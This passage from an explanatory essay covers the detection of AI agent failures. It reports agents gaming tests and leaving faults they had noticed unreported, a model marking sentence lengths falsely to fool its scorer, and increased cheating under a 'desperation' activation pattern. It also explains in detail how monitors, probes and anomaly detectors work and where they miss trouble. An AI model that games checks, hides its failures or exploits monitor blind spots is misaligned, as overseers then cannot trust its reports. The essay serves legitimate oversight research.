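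Agents often noticed the faults without reporting them. Across all conditions, a program reading their working notes found a concern about the tests in 44% of attempts, but the agents mentioned one in the submitted answer in only 12%. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) found an even wider gap in 467 cases of cheating. In 97% of them, the agent recognised in its reasoning that cheating conflicted with its instructions, but what it told the user varied widely by model.

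Of the 154 reports that agents filed through Gomez's tool, 153 correctly identified the fault, but every problem in that part of the experiment had a fault to find. Gomez also ran nine problems that had no fault, but agents didn't have the tool for those. It is therefore unknown how often they would have used it to report a test that was fine, and the likelihood ratio of their reports can't be calculated. The tool's instructions also said that reporting was always better than gaming the tests, so part of the improvement may come from that advice rather than the tool.

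These reports also differ from expressions of unease, because nearly all of them explained the fault and they usually explained how to fix it. The experiment shows that agents will report what they have worked out, but not that they would use the tool to say that something seems off.

### Teaching models to confess

Ordinary training doesn't reliably produce a model that admits its failures. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model 20 times on arithmetic puzzles, rewarding only correct answers. The 20 versions performed about equally well, solving between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but one admitted its failures 26% of the time and another 90%. Even tiny rounding differences in the computer's calculations could change how often a model admitted failure. When the researchers instead tied a stock phrase to a clear rule about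 when to use it, nearly every version followed the rule. Most of these models were far smaller than today's leading ones, though admissions also varied widely in a test with a model about 20 times larger.

Rewarding candour directly therefore makes sense. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to follow its answer with a confession, which lists what the answer should have achieved, assesses whether it did, and notes any doubts or difficult judgements. A separate scoring model rewards the confession only for honesty, and nothing admitted in it lowers the reward for the original answer.

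In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model couldn't count reliably, so it wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence to fool the program scoring it. In its confession, it admitted that the sentences didn't have those lengths.

A model could presumably cheat on the confession too, but Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that honesty is usually easier. If a hard task offers a 10% chance of an honest success and a 50% chance of fooling the scorer, the model does better by cheating. In the confession, it can show exactly how it cheated, which is easy to check, so admitting it should earn the reward more than half the time. In the word-count experiment, the same weak scorer judged both outputs. The model got better at fooling the scorer about the letters, while its confessions of failure became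 almost perfectly accurate.

In tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. OpenAI's wording suggests this is a share of all answers, not just the bad ones. If the model had misbehaved in 22% of its answers, for example, it would have failed to confess to one in five of those bad answers.

Almost all the missed confessions happened because the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't realised its mistake. This suggests that the models were rarely being deceptive, but it also makes confessions less useful as warnings. The trainee nurse who turned up the incubator's heat could have given an honest account of her shift without mentioning sepsis. Barak and colleagues acknowledge that a model may answer honestly but cover only the questions people thought to ask. Confessions also come after the work is finished,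 although an engineer could request one before approving a risky step.

Training a model to confess could also change how it does its ordinary work. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by putting the honest reporting in a model add-on that stays off until the main answer is complete.

### Does a model have anything like unease to report?

A nurse's worry starts with a change inside the nurse. For an agent's report to work the same way, the model would need an internal state that changes when something is wrong, and its words would have to depend on that state. Researchers can investigate both conditions without deciding whether the model feels anything. A smoke detector, for example, has an internal state that tracks smoke and triggers an alarm, but few people think it is worried. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) likewise studies introspection only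 "in a functional sense" and makes no claim about experience.

The best-known experiments come from Jack Lindsey at Anthropic, who first published them in 2025. A model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, as it runs. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Lindsey found the pattern of activations that corresponds to a concept, such as text in capital letters, and added it while the model was running. The experimenter told the model this might happen and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes said that it did and named the right concept before it had written anything that could have given the answer away. Lindsey warns that the rest of what it said about the experience may have been made up.

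Such tests need trials without an injection, because models tend to answer yes to questions like this, as *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) points out. Lindsey included such trials, and the instructions in a follow-up, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), tell the model that half of the trials have no injection.

A model may also register a change without reporting it. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) found that a downloadable model nearly always denied an injection, even though its activations showed signs of detection. Those signs faded in the last stages of processing. After the model read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, it reported 39.9% of injections instead of 0.3%, and false reports rose by only 0.6 percentage points. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a simple classifier used the activations to detect whether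 researchers had altered them, with 96% accuracy in one model and 75% in another.

*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) cites several follow-up studies, including one by Lederman and Mahowald whose title describes the ability as "content-agnostic". If that is right, a model can sometimes detect a change without identifying it, which is close to the definition of unease. But researchers made the changes in these experiments inside the model, so the results don't show that an on-call agent would notice trouble in a database or a pump.

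Emotion-like states might be more relevant, since they respond to the model's situation. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar et al., 2026) reports patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations that correspond to emotion concepts. Anthropic's summary for general readers (2026), published under the same title, suggests that models may develop these patterns because training pushes them to act like a character with human traits.

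The patterns affect what the model does. *The Anthropic Problem*, theaipsychologist's commentary on the research, reports that there were 171 of them, and that the model cheated more when researchers strengthened the one for desperation and less when they weakened it. Desperation goes with being stuck, but here it led the model to cut corners rather than ask for help. An agent would probably need training to respond to such a state by questioning its understanding, as anxious people sometimes do.

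These patterns may not track trouble reliably enough to serve as a warning. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) argues that they reflect how the model represents its situation, not whether its work is correct. It cites a case from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview in which patterns for positive emotions were active while the model presented a demonstrably wrong proof. An operator relying on those patterns would have been wrongly reassured. Researchers could find out how often this happens by testing the patterns on many ordinary tasks, as hospitals have tested nurses' worry as a warning sign.

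## Can a monitor detect trouble that the agent does not report?

An operator can also monitor an agent without waiting for it to report anything. Some monitors compare the agent's actions with its usual routine, and others measure activity inside the model. Another kind is a second language model that reads the transcript, the record of what the agent wrote, did and saw.

### Learning an agent's routine

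*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that learns what an agent normally does and flags departures. One test agent, in a simulated clinic, looks up a list of symptom keywords, requests the departments that suit the patient, and fetches each department's checklist. The monitor can check which tools the agent used and what they returned, but not the agent's reasoning.

1. From past normal runs, the monitor works out which tools come before which. The keyword list always comes first, while orthopaedics and psychiatry can come in either order.
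2. It splits each run into short units, such as keywords, then departments, then orthopaedics.
3. A language model summarises when each unit is appropriate. For orthopaedics, the condition might be knee pain or arm pain.
4. The monitor splits each new run in the same way and flags any unit it hasn't seen before. If every unit is familiar, a language model checks the conditions. Sending a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department would fail this check.

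The researchers created 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs for the clinic, and the same numbers for an agent that handles purchase requests at a car manufacturer. Half of the abnormal runs contained new sequences of actions, and the other half followed a familiar sequence with the wrong content. With the language model DeepSeek-V3, TraceAegis caught 96% of the abnormal clinic runs and 93% of the abnormal purchasing runs.

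TraceAegis also seems to have raised few false alarms, since 97% of its clinic warnings and 93% of its purchasing warnings were correct. But the published figures imply that half of the test runs were abnormal, which would be very unusual in real use. They also imply that TraceAegis wrongly flagged about 3% of normal clinic runs and 7% of normal purchasing runs. These rates give likelihood ratios of about 29 and 13, meaning that a warning was about 29 times as likely in an abnormal clinic run as in a normal one, and about 13 times as likely for purchasing.

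In another test at a technology company, staff tampered with an agent that looks for security flaws, and TraceAegis caught 132 of the 140 altered sequences. In one sequence, the agent wrote its report before running the check the report depended on.

These agents all follow a fairly fixed workflow, but many other agents don't. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026) analysed 143,209 runs by coding agents and found that even equally successful agents work very differently. On the same 110 tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol took 12.8 actions on average and Claude Opus 5 took 47.6. Opus 4.8, the version before Opus 5, took 33.2, so a monitor trained on the older version might flag the newer one for working normally.

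Each agent has a recognisable style. Using averages from half of the software projects, the researchers could pick out the same agent from 111 candidates in the other half 85% of the time, though differences in the tasks may have helped. A monitor could therefore have a separate baseline for each agent, but an average over many runs doesn't show how far a single run can differ from that baseline before it should cause concern.

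### Do agents leave traces of worry?

CONCERN works because worried nurses check their patients more often. An agent might leave a similar trace by repeating a check, reasoning for longer or re-reading a file.

There is fairly good evidence that repetition is a sign of trouble. *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (2025) found that repeated actions were strongly linked with failure in coding agents. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a test for stalled reasoning, which flags two consecutive steps if their wording overlaps by more than 75%. It flagged an agent that was trying to give up but kept announcing the same decision. This agent was already stuck, whereas a nurse's extra checks can begin while the patient still seems fairly well.

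The length of a run is harder to interpret. In *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025), failed runs were 12.6% to 82.5% longer than successful ones, depending on the agent and the task set. But agents also take longer on hard tasks and fail them more often. Suppose an agent takes 20 steps on every easy task and solves 90 out of 100, and takes 50 steps on every hard task and solves 10 out of 100. Its failed runs average 47 steps and its successful ones 23, even though a monitor could learn only the task's difficulty from the length of a run.

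Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, looked for this problem in 9,374 runs by 19 coding agents on the same 500 tasks. Every agent's failed runs were longer than its successful ones. On the same task, however, agents that succeeded took more steps than agents that failed, 44.0 on average against 39.6, which may be because better agents work more thoroughly. Each agent tried each task only once, so the study can't show whether a run that is unusually long for a particular agent and task is a bad sign.

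Agents that spent more of their steps on testing generally solved more tasks, so extra checking was, if anything, a good sign. An agent's habits also hardly changed with the size of the fix. Strong agents spent 35% to 37% of their steps on testing, for small and large fixes alike. CONCERN depends on nurses checking some patients more than others, so a similar monitor would have nothing to compare if an agent checked everything equally. But Mehtiyev and Assunção also show that the size of a fix is a poor guide to its difficulty, so agents may still check more when something looks wrong.

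How much an agent checks its work also depends on its reasoning setting. Badertdinov and Golubev tested Claude Opus 4.8 at its lowest and highest reasoning settings. The share of runs in which it reviewed its work after the last edit rose from 12.7% at the lowest setting to 66.8% at the highest. A monitor that used this checking as a sign of worry would mostly be detecting the setting.

Pan, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested such traces most directly in *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals*. They collected 2,183 runs in which agents built on five models carried out tasks on websites. After each step, they computed 31 simple measures, such as how often the agent had repeated an action, looped or received an error. They combined these in a formula that estimated whether the run had gone wrong. The formula's AUROC ranged from 0.68 to 0.85 across models and task sets, compared with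 0.54 to 0.69 for the agents' stated confidence.

Pan and colleagues' results look better than those of Li and colleagues, who found that agents' stated confidence halfway through a web search predicted little. Several measures of how unsure the model was about each word it wrote did no better, and combining them didn't help. But Li and colleagues were predicting the final result, while Pan and colleagues were mostly detecting whether the agent had already made the mistake that would ruin the run. Loops and errors are often consequences of such a mistake.

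Some signs of trouble appear early. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) reports that a formula could predict many later failures using only an agent's first use of a tool, including how many words the result shared with the question. The formula may have been detecting a poor search result rather than anything like worry in the agent.

None of these studies tested the closest equivalent of CONCERN, which would compare how much checking an agent does on one job with how much it usually does on similar jobs at the same setting, then see whether the difference predicts failure.

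### Measuring activity inside the model

A monitor can also read a model's activations. One tool for this is a probe, which computes a weighted sum of the activations. To train it, researchers record the activations while the model handles many cases labelled good or bad, then find weights that make the sum high for bad cases and low for good ones. The monitor computes this sum for each new case and raises an alarm if it is too high.

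A probe must be trained on examples of trouble and may not detect other kinds. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained a probe to distinguish common misconceptions from correct statements, then used it to detect when a model was answering questions by a faulty rule. The probe's average AUROC was only 0.64, although similar probes had worked much better in earlier research on models with deliberately hidden behaviour.

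Anomaly detection needs only normal examples, as with the programs that listen for faulty machines. Researchers measure how far each new case's activations are from those recorded during normal work. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which counts a difference as large if normal cases rarely vary in that way:

D(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

In the formula, x is the list of activations for the new case, μ is their average in normal cases, and Σ is a table of how much each activation varies and which ones vary together. The raised T turns a column into a row so that the multiplication works. With a single activation, the formula gives how many standard deviations it is from the average.

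For example, a pump's speed and loudness might normally rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. If both are two standard deviations above average, the measure gives a distance of 2.1. If loudness is two standard deviations above average but speed is two below, the distance is 8.9. Each reading is equally far from its own average in both cases, but the second distance is larger because the pump is rarely so loud when it runs slowly.

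Paul Christiano proposed a more ambitious method in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, published in 2022 by the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research group. He imagined a diamond in a vault and a model that predicts what the security cameras will show. The model predicts a picture of a diamond whether the diamond stays where it is or a thief replaces it with a convincing fake. Christiano suggested finding an explanation of how the model normally arrives at this prediction, then checking whether the same explanation holds in each new case.

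This would catch cases where the output looks right for the wrong reason. It would also avoid flagging unusual inputs that the model handles in its normal way, which ordinary anomaly detection may flag. But ARC had no adequate definition of an explanation at the time and thought there was a good chance that finding explanations for real models would be impossible.

Later experiments mostly tested simpler measures. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) used models trained to answer correctly when a question mentioned Alice and to follow an unreliable rule when it mentioned Bob. The detector learned from easy questions that mentioned Alice, then had to distinguish hard questions that mentioned Bob from hard ones that mentioned Alice. EleutherAI, the research group that ran the study, reports an average AUROC of 0.95 in its *MAD research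 update*.

But the detector could have scored well just by detecting Bob's name. When the group used many different names, the best method that judged one case at a time scored 0.87. A method that first processed the whole batch of test questions scored 0.94, but an operator who wants to stop an agent can't wait for a batch.

Johnston and colleagues then compared two small models. The table gives the average AUROC of their detectors on four kinds of question.

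| Type of question | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Populations of cities | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Whether a text is positive or negative | 0.49 | 0.53 |

The detectors did well on arithmetic but were sometimes no better than chance on other questions, even where the model had learned to behave differently for Bob. Johnston and colleagues conclude that "no detector is effective across all models and tasks". The detectors also did worse on Llama, the more capable model, though two models are too few to show a trend.

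The group also tried methods that estimate how much each part of a model affects its answer, which is closer to Christiano's idea. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* reports that these did not consistently do better than methods that look only at activations. The result is disappointing, but it doesn't settle whether the full proposal could work, because none of the methods produced the kind of explanation it requires.

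*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) describes a newer approach, in which a public model is trained to reproduce a suspect model's activations on harmless text. The public model learns the suspect's ordinary behaviour but not a hidden one that harmless text doesn't trigger, so a large difference between the two models' activations on a new input is a warning sign. Haselhorst and colleagues report that this reliably exposed hidden behaviour in several models.

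A monitor that detects unusual reasoning may still miss an honest mistake, such as an agent misreading its situation. The trainee nurse who turned up the incubator's heat was reasoning in her usual way, so such a monitor would probably have missed her error.

### Asking another model to read the transcript

A monitor that reads transcripts needs instructions but no training data. *When Evidence is Sparse* (2026) instructs a language model to follow an agent through household tasks turn by turn, raise an alarm if the agent is stuck in a loop, handles the wrong object or keeps failing, and otherwise keep watching. The model is also told to be "confident but not overly aggressive", which leaves it to decide how many false alarms are too many.

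Liu, Ruan and colleagues also tested language models without TraceAegis's learned rules on the same runs. On the clinic runs, GPT-OSS-120B caught 78% of the abnormal ones and, by the same backward calculation, wrongly flagged about 2% of the normal ones. With the rules, it caught 97% but wrongly flagged about 8%, so its likelihood ratio fell from about 39 to 13. For DeepSeek-V3, the rules increased the share of abnormal runs caught and reduced the share of normal runs wrongly flagged.

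The plain models had the most trouble when a familiar sequence had the wrong content. In one purchasing example, a request for a supplier audit, which is a service, went to the equipment division. A reader that doesn't know how the company divides its work has little reason to find this odd. GPT-OSS-120B caught 13 of 150 such cases alone and 130 with the rules.

A monitor that reads transcripts can also locate a mistake afterwards. Pan and colleagues used Gemini 3.5 Flash to search failed runs for the first serious error that the agent never corrected. People also checked 150 of the runs, and in 80% of these the model's choice was within one step of theirs. But this task is easier than watching a run whose outcome is unknown, because each run was already known to have failed.

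A separate reader may have the same advantage as the newcomers who spotted problems in nuclear plants, since it has no earlier assessment to defend. Fresh copies of Claude Mythos 5 recognised most of the signs of the real internet that the working model had explained away. But Kaddour and colleagues found that a second agent reading finished code was barely better than chance at telling whether it worked. A fresh reader probably helps more when the evidence is plain and the agent is committed to a wrong explanation than when the fault is subtle. None of these tests measured how often a reader flags runs that have no problem in everyday work.

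### One bad run in 10,000

Suppose a company's agents complete a million runs, and 100 of them, or one in 10,000, go seriously wrong. Their monitor catches 99% of the bad runs and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones, which is better than any monitor described above. It catches 99 bad runs and raises 9,999 false alarms, or about 100 for each bad run it catches.

| Share of good runs wrongly flagged | False alarms | False alarms for each bad run caught |
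|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 101 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 10 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 1 |

If TraceAegis did as well here as in the clinic, it would raise about 350 false alarms for each bad run it caught. Catching all the bad runs instead of 99 in 100 would barely change that ratio, so developers should mainly try to reduce false alarms.

If each check costs £100 of an engineer's time, the company spends about £10,000 for every bad run it finds. That is reasonable for runs that might delete a live database, but not for runs that might spoil a daily summary.

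The company could monitor only the runs that can do serious damage. If one in 500 of those goes wrong, the same monitor raises about five false alarms for each real one.

A second monitor could also check the first one's warnings. If it confirms 90% of the real warnings and 1% of the false ones, engineers receive about 89 real warnings and 100 false ones. This works only if the two monitors make different mistakes. If both react to the same harmless change, such as a new version of the agent, the second might confirm half of the false warnings, and engineers would receive about 5,000 of them.

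### When the records look normal

Even a monitor that never raised a false alarm would miss trouble that leaves no sign in the agent's records. An agent running the Texas City tower would have recorded the display's false liquid level, and a monitor that checked only that reading would have found nothing wrong. The robot that never touched its target would have passed such a check too, because its records showed every episode completing normally.

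A missing step is easier to detect. If the clinic agent skipped the question about departments, TraceAegis should flag the unfamiliar sequence. But Wang, Pei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agent System Operations* that an agent can fail at a task without any visible abnormality. Their example is an agent that stops investigating the cause of a fault before it has looked closely enough.

The records of a failed run can be complete and still look like good work. In the study by Mehtiyev and Assunção, all 19 coding agents failed 12 tasks that needed a change of only a few lines. The best agents found the right file every time, and their fixes passed their own tests. In one task, a program for drawing graphs doubled a figure's resolution each time someone saved and reopened it on certain screens. The agent changed four files that control the display, but the fault was in how the program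 saved figures. A monitor that checks for loops, errors or unusual steps would have found nothing to flag in this run, but someone who knew the program well might have flagged it.

If a monitor has evidence that the agent didn't produce, such as results from a test written by someone else, camera footage or a report from a person beside the machine, it can catch more of the failures that the agent doesn't report.
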